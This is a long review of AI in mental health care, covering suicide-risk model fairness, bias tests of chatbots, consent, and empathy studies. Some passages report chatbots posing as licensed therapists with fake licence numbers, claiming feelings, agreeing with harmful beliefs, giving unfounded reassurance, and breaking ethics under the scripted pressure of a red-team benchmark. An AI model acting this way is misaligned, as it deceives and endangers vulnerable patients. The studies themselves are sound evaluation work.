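REACH VET, the VA's suicide-risk model for veterans, drew criticism over its choice of variables. The Fuller Project's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reported that the model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. The model left out partner violence and military sexual trauma, meaning sexual assault or harassment during service. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell the VA they have experienced such trauma.

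Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the VA, replied that the agency had considered sexual trauma but found it wasn't among the strongest predictors. He said that divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women.

Miller may well be right about the statistics, but they don't address the criticism. The developers chose the model's variables for how well they predicted suicide among all patients. Only about 800,000 of the VA's 9 million patients are women, so a variable that matters mainly for women adds little to overall accuracy. The developers' method could drop such a variable even if it was one of the best predictors for women. Comparing the model's sensitivity for women with and without the variable would show whether leaving it out matters. The VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans the model had flagged.

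Nextgov/FCW (2024) reported on a Senate proposal that would have required the VA to add "risk factors weighted for women". According to McCarthy, the VA introduced REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the developers of a new model used data on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors. It describes the model's performance as equitable across demographic groups but gives no figures. Anyone relying on that description should look for sensitivity and calibration by sex and race, along with the number of suicides in each group.

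Removing race from a model doesn't guarantee equal performance. The new version still uses information about the area where a veteran lives, which is often related to race in the United States. Dropping race could remove an unjustified preference for White veterans, or it could remove information that helped identify people at risk in another group. Comparing each group's results before and after the change would show which happened.

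It is even less certain whether women benefit once the programme flags them. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* found no link between the original programme and suicide deaths, but 92.3% of the observations were of men. If women had died at the same rate as men, they would account for about 44 of the 566 suicides within six months, far too few to detect a modest effect.

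### Stigma and race in language models

A clinic can't easily calculate sensitivity for a chatbot's ordinary replies, because there is no simple list of right answers. Researchers instead change one stated fact about a person and see whether the chatbot's response changes.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models show more stigma towards some diagnoses than others. They gave models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles. They then asked the models questions that sociologists use to measure stigma, such as how willing the model would be to work closely with the person and how likely the person was to be violent. The models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia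 and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and larger, newer models did no better than older ones.

This is direct evidence that the model's answers differ by diagnosis, but only indirect evidence about care. A model that gives a prejudiced answer to a survey question might still reply kindly to a user with schizophrenia. The clinic can check how its chatbot replies to users by sending it the same request for help with sleep twice, once mentioning a diagnosis of depression and once a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

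Morgado describes a similar experiment with race, by Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025). They gave ten psychiatric cases to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a smaller model called NewMes-15, and either left out the patient's race, implied that the patient was African American or stated it. The models tended to propose worse treatment when race was stated or implied, but their diagnoses changed little, so a test of diagnoses alone would have missed most of the problem. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Morgado doesn't give the versions of the commercial models, so the result can't be tied to a particular product.

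*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. For the fairness test, the researchers took conversations in which someone seeks emotional support and used GPT-4 to remove clues to the person's identity. They then varied race, gender, age, religion and socioeconomic status, and compared the models' replies for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. They measured unfairness by the gap between the best and worst group scores and by the spread of scores across all groups.

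None of the 12 models, which included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, did well on all eight aspects of trustworthiness in the benchmark. Xiong and colleagues list unstable replies, excessive agreement with users and poor adherence to professional ethics as the main weaknesses of general-purpose models. Unfairness isn't on that list, which is mildly encouraging. But the benchmark removes linguistic clues, including dialect, and real users more often reveal their background through how they write than by stating their race. The benchmark also uses another language model, GPT-4.1, as a judge, which could share the biases it is supposed to detect.

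The clinic therefore needs to run its own test on the version it would buy. Staff could write 50 realistic messages, make versions of each that differ only in the writer's stated background or dialect, and send each version several times, because a generative chatbot's replies to the same message vary. Clinicians could then rate all the replies without knowing which version prompted each one.

### Who gets access at all

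These tests cover only people who use the tool. Suppose that of the 2,000 patients who sign up for the clinic's chatbot, 1,800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. That is 22.5% of group A but only 10% of group B, and this gap would remain even if the chatbot treated every user equally well. Some patients have no smartphone or can't afford enough data. Others have difficulty reading, or share a room and can't type in private. Older people are much less likely to use chatbots for support. If the clinic closed its telephone line to pay for the chatbot, it would worsen this digital divide.

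But even an imperfect tool can reach people whom existing services don't. For many of them, the realistic alternative is a long wait or no care. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (Roca, Zangri and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that about 45% of European adults with major depression, bipolar disorder or psychotic disorders don't get even minimally adequate care. The shortage is far worse in poor countries. *Telepsychiatry and Artificial Intelligence* (Bobkov, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-income countries have more than forty times as many specialists per person as low-income ones.

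The strongest evidence of wider access comes from England's National Health Service, where people can refer themselves for talking therapy. Limbic Access is a chatbot that collects the information for a referral and passes it to staff, who assess the person. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 services that used it with 14 similar ones that didn't, covering about 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 6% in the services without the chatbot and by 15% in those with it, where they rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among nonbinary people. Some users said in their feedback that they valued being able to disclose problems without a person there to judge them.

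The 179% increase looks more dramatic than it is, because few nonbinary people had referred themselves before. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so services that bought the chatbot may also have been trying to reach minorities in other ways, and several of the researchers worked for Limbic. More referrals don't necessarily mean more people recover. Even so, the comparison with similar services makes it unlikely that a general rise in demand explains the whole result. The finding concerns a tool that brings people to human care, and may not apply to one that replaces it.

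### When the measures conflict

A model usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. The reason is arithmetic. If a share *p* of a group will come to harm, the share of flagged people in that group who will come to harm is:

*p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose 2% of the clinic's men and 1% of its women will come to harm, and the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 93% for both. About 15% of the men it flags will come to harm, but only 8% of the women. The clinic could make a flag indicate the same risk for both by setting a higher threshold for women, but the model would then miss more of the women who will come to harm. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally in 2016 that when groups have different underlying risks, an imperfect model can't be calibrated for each group and also have equal error rates.

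The conflict appears in real data. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicides overall but 82.4% of those among veterans involved with the criminal legal system. This group has one of the highest suicide rates in the VA, so more of its members score high enough to be flagged. Equalizing sensitivity by flagging fewer of them would miss more suicides in this group without catching more in others.

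In *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning*, disparate impact was below 0.8 for some groups defined by sex and race, yet most of the same models were fair by a measure based on error rates. The more accurate model can also be the less fair one. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model for suicide by any method with one for firearm suicide only. For a programme that would reach only the veterans at highest risk, the general model found more of the firearm suicides, but the firearm model was fairer by sex and by race and ethnicity.

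The right measure depends on what happens to the people a tool flags. If they get a phone call, the worst error is missing someone, so equal sensitivity across groups matters most. If a flag could contribute to detention, false alarms do much more harm, and the clinic should compare how often they occur in each group. Calibration matters whenever a clinician reads the score as a probability.

A supplier shouldn't make this choice alone, because it can pick whichever measure its product passes. The director should make it with clinicians and patients, including patients from the groups most likely to lose out. Before they see any results, they should also agree on the largest gap between groups they would accept. Setting different thresholds for different groups may raise questions of discrimination law, so they need legal advice before trying it.

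For the invented clinic's call list, they might choose sensitivity and a maximum gap of ten percentage points. On six months of records, the model's gap is 20 points, with an interval that includes both no gap and a gap of nearly 40 points. The model hasn't passed, and the supplier should have to produce more data before the clinic signs.

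## Obtaining consent and leaving people a real choice

Even if new data closed the gap between groups, the hypothetical clinic's risk model would still score 10,000 people who never asked for this, and a nurse would phone some of them about suicide. Patients do sign up for the chatbot, but a signature doesn't show that they know what they are agreeing to.

### The five elements of consent

Consent to care is valid when a patient has the relevant information, understands it, has the mental capacity to decide, chooses freely and can withdraw later. AI tools make all five conditions harder to meet.

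The information patients receive before consenting goes out of date when suppliers later change their software. In *Using AI in psychological practice*, an article on the Australian Psychological Society's recent guidelines, the guidelines' lead expert, Gemma Sharp, notes that some AI note-takers now suggest next steps for a client. A patient who agreed only to note-taking could, within a few months, have software that also advises on their treatment.

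Users can understand everything in an app's consent text and still not know what might go wrong. Deveci and Ekmekci found the consent language generally understandable in all four apps they examined, but three had no standardized disclosure of risks and limitations.

A patient's capacity to consent can vary with illness. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, point out that problems with attention, mood, understanding or reasoning can affect a psychiatric patient's ability to decide. A diagnosis alone doesn't remove capacity, but a patient who carefully declined recording might later agree to anything during a manic episode.

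Compulsory care limits free choice. Under a draft revision of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics*, counsellors respect a mandated client's refusal of services but discuss the consequences of refusing, which can include a report of noncompliance. A clinic should therefore record a refusal of software separately from a refusal of treatment, so that staff do not report a patient to a court for declining to use a chatbot.

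A waiting list is a more common source of pressure. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) links chatbot use partly to a shortage of providers and to insurance problems that leave many people without other options. People can still give valid consent when their alternatives are bad, as patients do when they agree to chemotherapy. It matters more whether the clinic has made the alternatives worse. If it offers a chatbot to people who are waiting and keeps their place in the queue, it gives them an extra option. If it counts the chatbot as their treatment and removes them from the list, they lose their place by accepting.

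Withdrawing consent affects only what happens afterwards. A patient can stop using a chatbot, but a model may already have learned from their messages, so patients need to know this before they send their first message.

### Why autonomy seems like a minor concern

Rahsepar Meadi's review counted autonomy as a concern in only 12 of 101 articles because of how the team sorted concerns. Respect for people's own decisions is a large part of why privacy, transparency and deception matter. Privacy lets people decide who knows about their illness. Transparency gives them the facts they need to choose a tool, and deception leads them to choose one thing and get another. Gooding and Kariotis, whom the review quotes, describe privacy as an expression of "claims to dignity and self-determination".

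The 12 articles deal mostly with pressure that begins after a patient has signed up. A chatbot might recommend treatment based on values it assumes patients hold, such as wanting to return to work quickly, and this could steer even a patient who consented freely to using it. It might also use its authority to sell patients something. Some people comply more readily with robots than with humans.

### Taking a chatbot for a person

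Some chatbots encourage this mistake. 404 Media reported in 2025 on "therapists" that users had built with Meta's AI Studio. One claimed a doctorate and over ten years of experience, gave a licence number, and offered to help the reporter verify it.

*Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, a framework for rating therapy chatbots, rates whether a chatbot discloses from the start that it isn't human, and marks it down for posing as a professional. Some laws now require this disclosure too. But one notice may not be enough. Rahsepar Meadi cites writers who worry that some patients will still believe a person or a malevolent force is behind the screen, and others who worry about children, people with dementia and people with delusions.

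### Overestimating what a chatbot can treat

A user who knows that a chatbot is software may still expect too much of it. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, call this therapeutic misconception. In research ethics, the term describes trial participants who assume that the study's treatment was chosen for their benefit, when the aim is to gain knowledge. Chatbot users with this misconception underestimate the chatbot's limits and overestimate its therapeutic help.

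Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon trace the misconception to marketing, the bond users form with a chatbot, biased design and a lack of support for users' autonomy. Woebot's website, for example, stated that the product should "not replace clinical care" but also suggested that it could provide the kind of support needed to eliminate waiting lists.

They also invent a patient called Jane, who has lost her job and can't afford weekly therapy. Her therapist offers a $10-a-month chatbot, with human sessions only as needed. Jane improves, then becomes suicidal after starting a new job. The chatbot offers exercises and helplines and alerts the therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed that the chatbot couldn't give her the care she needed.

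Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon attribute this to Jane's misunderstanding, since the therapist had explained that the chatbot was meant to support the therapy. But the therapist had also replaced weekly sessions with the chatbot, so Jane's conclusion was reasonable, and a better consent form wouldn't have changed it.

There is little research on the misconception. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found it in only two articles. Patients need to know which problems the clinic's own chatbot has helped with in trials, and for how long. The clinic shouldn't correct the misconception by telling them that chatbots can't help, since some users do improve in the short term.

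### What happened at Koko

Koko is a nonprofit service where people describe a problem and receive short, anonymous replies from other users. In October 2022 it let those helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies that they could edit, send or reject. The test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages.

Koko co-founder Rob Morris described the experiment with AI-assisted messages on Twitter in January 2023. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Morris wrote that users rated these messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times fell by half. He added, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress.

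Morris then disputed that reading. He told Gizmodo (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*) that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, that Koko had explained the feature during sign-up, and that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist updated its story, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), to include the note.

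If his account is right, the accusation of complete secrecy is wrong, but the disclosure was still poor. Koko's Discord server promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you". Users there already dealt with a Koko bot that asked multiple-choice questions and passed messages along, so they could have thought the note referred to the bot delivering the message rather than to its writer. A note on a finished message also comes too late for someone who would have refused to receive such a message.

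No ethics board reviewed the test. Morris argued that it was exempt from consent requirements because he didn't plan to publish the results. Edwards first reported that US law generally requires consent for such research, then corrected this because the law covers only federal research projects. The test may therefore have been legal, but a plan not to publish makes no difference to the person who receives the message.

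### Whether disclosure changes what people think or do

Koko later let users choose whether to involve AI, and most opted out, according to National Geographic. That suggests many people in the earlier test would have declined AI involvement if given the choice.

Experiments also show that people rate the same text less favourably when it is attributed to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a randomised UK study in which people judged a written example of a consent discussion. When the researchers attributed it to AI, 59.5% were satisfied, compared with more than 93% when they attributed it to a junior doctor or surgeon. Even so, 87.6% considered the AI-supported consent valid. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies with 6,282 participants, who rated AI-written replies to their emotional situations as more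 empathic when the replies were labelled as human-written.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI can also help. Rahsepar Meadi mentions a small study in which participants opened up more when they thought they were talking to a computer.

These results mostly concern ratings, often of a single exchange, so they don't show whether disclosure makes treatment less effective. Some writers defend deception because they think it makes chatbots work better, and one has proposed a "deception mode" that users could switch on for a more human-like chatbot. Such a mode would at least let users choose in advance, which they can't do if the software is hidden from everyone. If people value a reply less once they know its source, they wanted to know the source.

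### Four separate consents

The clinic may need consent for four different things, and agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the rest.

| Consent | What the patient agrees to | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | A recording, a transcript and a draft note that the clinician corrects | The clinician writes the note and care continues |
| Risk score | Regular analysis of the record, and a score that staff can see | Clinicians still ask about suicide in the usual way |
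| Chatbot | Conversations with software, their storage, and a nurse reading flagged passages | The patient keeps their appointments, place in the queue and access to the telephone line |
| Contact after an alert | A call to an agreed number, and perhaps to a named relative | Staff explain when they would still have to act in an emergency |

AI notes are spreading fast enough that The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) warned patients about them. Refusing them can mean that a clinician is slower to notice a patient's behaviour. In the Dubai simulation by Bokhari and colleagues, a psychiatrist who was typing took longer to notice that an actor playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder was picking at her dress. Patients should hear about this benefit of AI notes as well as the recording, and about errors such as a note that wrongly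 described someone's mood as "euphoric".

Consent to be contacted after an alert needs a separate conversation because a call can surprise people or even endanger them. A woman with a violent partner may not want a nurse to leave a message about suicide on a shared phone.

Professional guidance supports separate consents. The APS guidelines require written consent for each tool that uses client data, influences clinical decisions or contributes to records, and reject blanket consent to "AI". *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* (Pillay, 2025) recommends that clinicians disclose any use of AI in treatment, including its possible effects on diagnosis, access and cost. The American Counseling Association's draft would require counsellors to switch off AI settings when clients ask, and bar them from ending a client's care for refusing AI notes.

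Not all such documents are binding. The counselling association withdrew its draft while it reviewed comments, and a final version is due in the fall of 2026. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes its 2026 work-group report as neither American Psychological Association (APA) policy nor a practice guideline. The APA's *Companion Checklist* (2026) is a preliminary guide that includes a question about whether a tool comes with consent guidance or a sample form, or requires the provider to confirm that patients have consented. A form is useful, but a box ticked by a busy clinician is very weak evidence that patients consented.

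### Scoring patients who haven't agreed

One argument for scoring patients without specific consent is that clinicians already review records for signs of danger without asking permission each time, and the model uses the same records. Another is that asking everyone to opt in would leave out people at risk. When it scores everyone, the clinic's model flags 120 of the 200 patients who will come to serious harm. If 60% of those 200 opted in, it would flag 72, and if 40% did, it would flag 48. The lower figure may be more realistic, since the most seriously ill patients are the most likely to refuse.

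However, a score creates new information about a person, beyond speeding up the reading of existing information. Patients described their symptoms to get treatment, and may not expect software to turn those descriptions into a prediction that their next clinician will see. Most of the resulting calls would be false alarms. Some patients who learned about the scoring afterwards would probably tell their therapist less. The benefit is also uncertain. REACH VET produced no significant difference in deaths, so flagging 72 more people would not necessarily save them all.

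The APS guidelines support asking clients for consent to a risk score. The score uses their data, influences decisions and enters the record, so it meets all three conditions for written consent. But the guidelines are written for psychologists who choose a tool for their own clients, and a clinic-wide safety check is somewhat different.

If local law allows it, individual notice with an easy opt-out is a defensible compromise for a score that only prompts a supportive phone call. If 5% of patients opted out, and opting out was unrelated to risk, the model would still flag about 114 of the 200. The clinic shouldn't describe this as consent, because someone who never opened the letter hasn't agreed to anything. It should also promise in the notice to use the score only for these calls. Sharing the score with an insurer would need the patient's explicit agreement, and staff shouldn't use a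 score obtained this way to support detention.

### A consent conversation for the chatbot

A nurse at the clinic could introduce the chatbot like this:

> "This is a computer program, and nobody is typing the replies. It can help you practise the exercises from your sessions and keep track of your mood. It sometimes gets things wrong, and it can't diagnose you or change your medication. If it picks up that you might be in danger, it shows you emergency numbers and alerts a nurse, who reads that message and a few around it. It can miss signs of danger. The program runs all night, but our staff don't work then. On weekdays between nine and five, we'll try to call you the same day. If you write on Friday night, nobody here will see it until Monday, so please call the emergency number. The company deletes most conversations after 30 days and keeps flagged ones longer. Our contract doesn't let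 it train its software on them. You don't have to use this. If you say no, you keep your appointments, your place on the waiting list and our phone line. You can stop later without giving a reason. Would you like a few days to think about it?"

The nurse then asks the patient to explain the arrangement in their own words, a method known as teach-back. It is easy to answer yes to "Do you understand?", so a better question is "Suppose you write on Saturday night that you want to die. What happens next?" If the patient says a nurse will ring, they have misunderstood the most dangerous limit of the service. The nurse should explain it again, and shouldn't sign the patient up while they still expect that call. The nurse can also ask who might read the messages and what the patient could do instead of using the chatbot.

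According to the surgical review, a completed teach-back doesn't by itself establish capacity, voluntariness or valid consent. A patient could repeat every fact and still believe that the nurse is secretly writing the chatbot's replies. The clinician therefore has to ask why the patient wants the chatbot and listen for whether they can apply the facts to their own situation.

### When to ask again

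Sharp describes consent as an ongoing discussion, since a client may feel completely differently a week later. The clinic should ask for consent again when the supplier adds a function, replaces the underlying model, changes how it uses data or gets a new owner. For a minor correction to the software, the clinic only needs to notify clients.

Changes in the patient, such as a serious relapse, a detention or a recovery, also matter. Someone with bipolar disorder could decide while well whether the clinic should pause the chatbot during a manic episode, and whom staff should call. Under the counselling association's draft, counsellors should seek assent from patients who can't consent and include them in decisions as far as possible. It's still worth asking the patient when a legal representative has signed.

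### What a real opt-out requires

An opt-out has to take effect in the software as well as on the form. If a patient declines the risk score, the model should stop processing their record, and clinicians should no longer see the old score. If they stop using the chatbot, they should know what the supplier will delete and what it has to keep.

The human alternative also needs staff. Pillay asks for one only "where feasible", which a clinic could use as an excuse not to provide it. If 200 patients decline the chatbot and want a 20-minute call with a nurse once a month instead, the calls will take about 67 hours of nurses' time a month. If the director hasn't budgeted for those hours, patients who refuse the chatbot will have no alternative.

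Some people will refuse AI in their care whatever the clinic offers. In *I Don't Trust AI*, a study of college-aged counselling clients, one participant said she would stop seeing a counsellor who used AI in connection with her sessions. A clinic can keep such a patient only if it offers her ordinary care without the software.

The director should compare waiting times and numbers of appointments between patients who accepted and those who declined. Sharp finds clients "almost too willing" to consent, so she should also be wary if almost nobody declines. Patients may like the tool, or they may never have realised they could say no.

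## Keeping empathy and continuity of care

Some patients refuse chatbots because they think software can't care about them. Reviews call this concern a lack of empathy, but the phrase covers four separate claims, and evidence for one has little bearing on the others.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| AI feels nothing | Theories of consciousness, and studies of what happens inside a model. Its replies can't settle the question, because it learned to write from people who have feelings. |
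| Its replies don't sound empathic | Ratings by people who don't know who wrote each reply |
| Patients don't feel understood | Ratings by people who describe their own troubles and know what is answering them |
| Patients do worse | Trials that compare symptoms, dropout and harm over months |

Most experiments test how the replies sound, and there AI usually does at least as well as people.

### How the replies sound

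*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) used readers' letters and experts' answers from a Swedish newspaper's advice column. The researchers gave GPT-4 twenty columns as examples, had it answer six other letters, and removed obvious signs of AI, such as bullet points, from its answers. 43 licensed clinicians, nearly all psychologists, rated answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

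| Rating | AI | Expert | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | No |
| Emotional empathy (sharing a feeling) | 3.45 | 3.05 | Yes |
| Cognitive empathy (understanding it) | 3.67 | 3.39 | No |
| Motivational empathy (wanting to help) | 3.66 | 3.27 | Yes |

The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. On average, they rated emotional empathy at 4.12 for answers they believed an expert had written and 2.42 for answers they attributed to AI. This gap could reflect prejudice against AI, but clinicians may also have guessed "expert" because they liked an answer. The team stopped recruiting before it reached the planned 64 clinicians. A single columnist wrote four of the six expert answers, so GPT-4 may mostly have outperformed one person's style.

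Unlike the experts in the Swedish study, the 13 therapists in *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) knew they were competing with a machine. They replied to 18 invented scenes from couple therapy, and colleagues picked the best reply to each. A panel of 830 Americans gave ChatGPT's replies an average of 27.7 out of 35 and the therapists' replies 26.1. The difference is about a third of a point per question on a seven-point scale, though Hatch and colleagues call it large. ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long as the therapists'.

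*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to routine care. The Danish study looked at internet-based therapy, in which therapists answer patients' written messages. Experienced clinicians rated replies to five invented messages from patients with persistent physical symptoms. Replies from Llama 3.1, an open model running on the team's own computers, scored 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.96 for the therapists' replies, and did somewhat better on empathy (4.31 against 4.08). In their comments, though, clinicians described Llama's replies as polished but generic. They also found them too empathetic at times, which the ratings couldn't show because more empathy always earned a higher score.

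Newer models may have a larger lead. In *Mind Companion* (2026), ten therapists or psychiatrists and one psychology student compared ten replies by GPT-5.2 with the original therapists' replies. On average, they rated GPT-5.2's replies 5.30 for therapeutic quality and the therapists' replies 3.52. Ten pairs is a very small sample, but together these studies are good evidence that AI can write an empathic message.

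### When people know who is answering

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled replies as human or AI themselves instead of relying on participants' guesses. Across nine studies, AI-written replies seemed more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human, and people felt better after reading them. Participants gave lower ratings when they suspected that AI had helped the supposed human writer. Therapists who send patients AI-drafted messages could face the same reaction if patients suspect that AI was involved.

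Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* adds that the label mattered when a reply expressed shared feeling or concern, but made almost no difference when it mainly showed understanding. Many participants chose to wait for a human instead of taking an immediate AI reply, and some waited just to have a person read their story without answering.

These experiments hold the text constant, but real patients get different text from a chatbot than from a person. In a study described in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when both were labelled accurately. The AI's better wording apparently offset the negative effect of its label.

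Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose each time whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. In three studies with imagined situations, people chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies higher. The AI replies scored 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 points higher when the human replies had been selected for quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders.

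People can feel understood by a chatbot, but many still want a person. A clinic that responds to that wish by citing empathy scores has misunderstood it.

### What a single reply leaves out

Rating a single message does not measure what a therapist has to do over months of therapy, which includes remembering what a patient said, noticing which subjects they avoid, and sometimes disagreeing with them and repairing the relationship afterwards.

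It may even favour the wrong habits. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), 17 therapists and several chatbots answered the same scripted messages from two fictional clients. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times, made 7.4 suggestions and wrote more than three times as many words. Because the clients' messages were fixed in advance, the study could not show what the therapists' questions would have uncovered.

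Comfort is also a doubtful sign of progress. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) analysed 1,573 real sessions with 37 clients. When therapists showed more empathy, clients disclosed slightly more. They also expressed more sadness, anxiety and fear, and less enjoyment. The correlations are small, but they suggest that a useful conversation can leave someone looking worse for a while.

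Clinicians' ratings also cannot replace patients' own. Researchers use questionnaires to measure the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. In *CARE* (2026), a language model trained to estimate these scores matched clients' own scores more closely than human counsellors did.

Users of some chatbots, including Therabot, have rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with therapists. But *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a bond with a language model works the way it does in human therapy. Evidence on outcomes is also limited. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites one review that found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety after three months, and another that found rigorous tests of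 efficacy for only 16% of interventions built on language models. Finding out whether patients do worse with a chatbot than with a therapist would require assigning patients to one or the other and following both groups for months, which none of these experiments did.

### Whether simulated empathy is enough

The ethicists Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel argued in 2023 that a chatbot can't be an equal partner in a conversation the way a human therapist can. They are concerned with how patients come to understand themselves. A patient who tries out a new view of their past needs a response from someone who can weigh that view against experience and stand behind an opinion, whereas a chatbot can produce the same response without holding any opinion. They would therefore restrict chatbots to specific functions.

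*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) raises the narrower objection that a language model can't truthfully say "I understand" or even "I'm sorry that happened".

According to Wenger and colleagues, defenders of simulated empathy argue that what matters is whether the recipient feels cared for, and that AI has the advantage of never tiring and being available almost anywhere. Therapists also perform empathy. A therapist seeing the seventh patient of the day may say "that sounds painful" out of training while feeling very little, and few people would call that fraud.

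The comparison with a tired therapist is a good one, but that therapist still knows what loss is, may lie awake over the patient next week, and has a duty to act if the patient is in danger. The value of this doesn't depend on whether the patient notices it. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* gives the example of a parent, whose empathy has value whether or not the child recognises it as genuine. Patients' reactions to a chatbot, whether comfort or distaste, therefore don't prove that it gives what a therapist gives or that it is useless.

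Simulated empathy is probably enough for someone who wants encouragement to finish a breathing exercise. It is least adequate when the patient needs a response from another person. For example, a patient who confesses something they are ashamed of may need to see that another person heard it and didn't reject them. Software can't meet that need because it has no relationship with the patient that it could withdraw.

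The honesty problem is easier to solve. The clinic can ask its supplier for replies such as "that sounds exhausting" instead of "I know how you feel". This change would lose little if the results of Rubin and colleagues carry over to patients, since replies that show understanding were received almost as well when labelled as AI.

### How chatbots breach professional ethics

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, looked at whole conversations. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors instructed models such as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 to follow cognitive behavioural therapy, and tried them out on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model wrote the counsellor's replies to clients from public transcripts. The team sorted the problems into 15 violations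 under five themes:

- **Poor adaptation:** the model applied one technique to everyone and ignored the client's culture.
- **Poor collaboration:** it lectured, or agreed with harmful beliefs. When a client felt that her father wished she had never been born, it treated this as a burden to sympathise with and never examined it.
- **Deceptive empathy:** it claimed feelings or a friendship it couldn't have. It told a bereaved client, "Oh, dear friend. I see you."
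- **Unfair discrimination:** one platform flagged accounts of abuse by women but not by men.
- **Unsafe handling of crises:** it told a lonely, depressed client that it was unable to help, and gave no helpline.

The study describes what can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it does. The psychologists' comments refer to "the chatbot", so they evidently knew they were judging an AI, and the labelling experiments suggest that this made them judge its empathy more harshly. The models are also old by now.

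Later tests cover newer models and report rates. In *When Support Crosses the Line*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) drew 106 principles from Chinese laws and professional codes and wrote 1,058 scenarios around them. A language model plays a user who wants the chatbot to break a principle and keeps pushing for up to 15 turns. Before each message, the software tests different kinds of pressure, such as urgency or "you're the only one I trust", in side conversations and favours those that bring the chatbot closest to breaking the principle.

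| Model | Breach in the first reply | Breach at any point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| SoulChat (for mental health) | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| ChatCounselor (for mental health) | 66.7% | 94.1% |

Ordinary patients don't search for the most effective pressure, so these rates are much higher than a clinic should expect. Qwen3-32B also played the simulated user and judged the replies, including its own. The two mental health models date from 2023, so their age may explain their results better than their purpose does. The rise within each row is the more useful finding, because a test of first replies alone would have missed about three-quarters of GPT-5.5's failures.

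Many of these failures come from attempts to be kind. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a similar test of three models, the most common breaches were giving unfounded reassurance, drifting into a professional role, and hinting at a special bond between the user and the chatbot. Explicit medical advice was less common.

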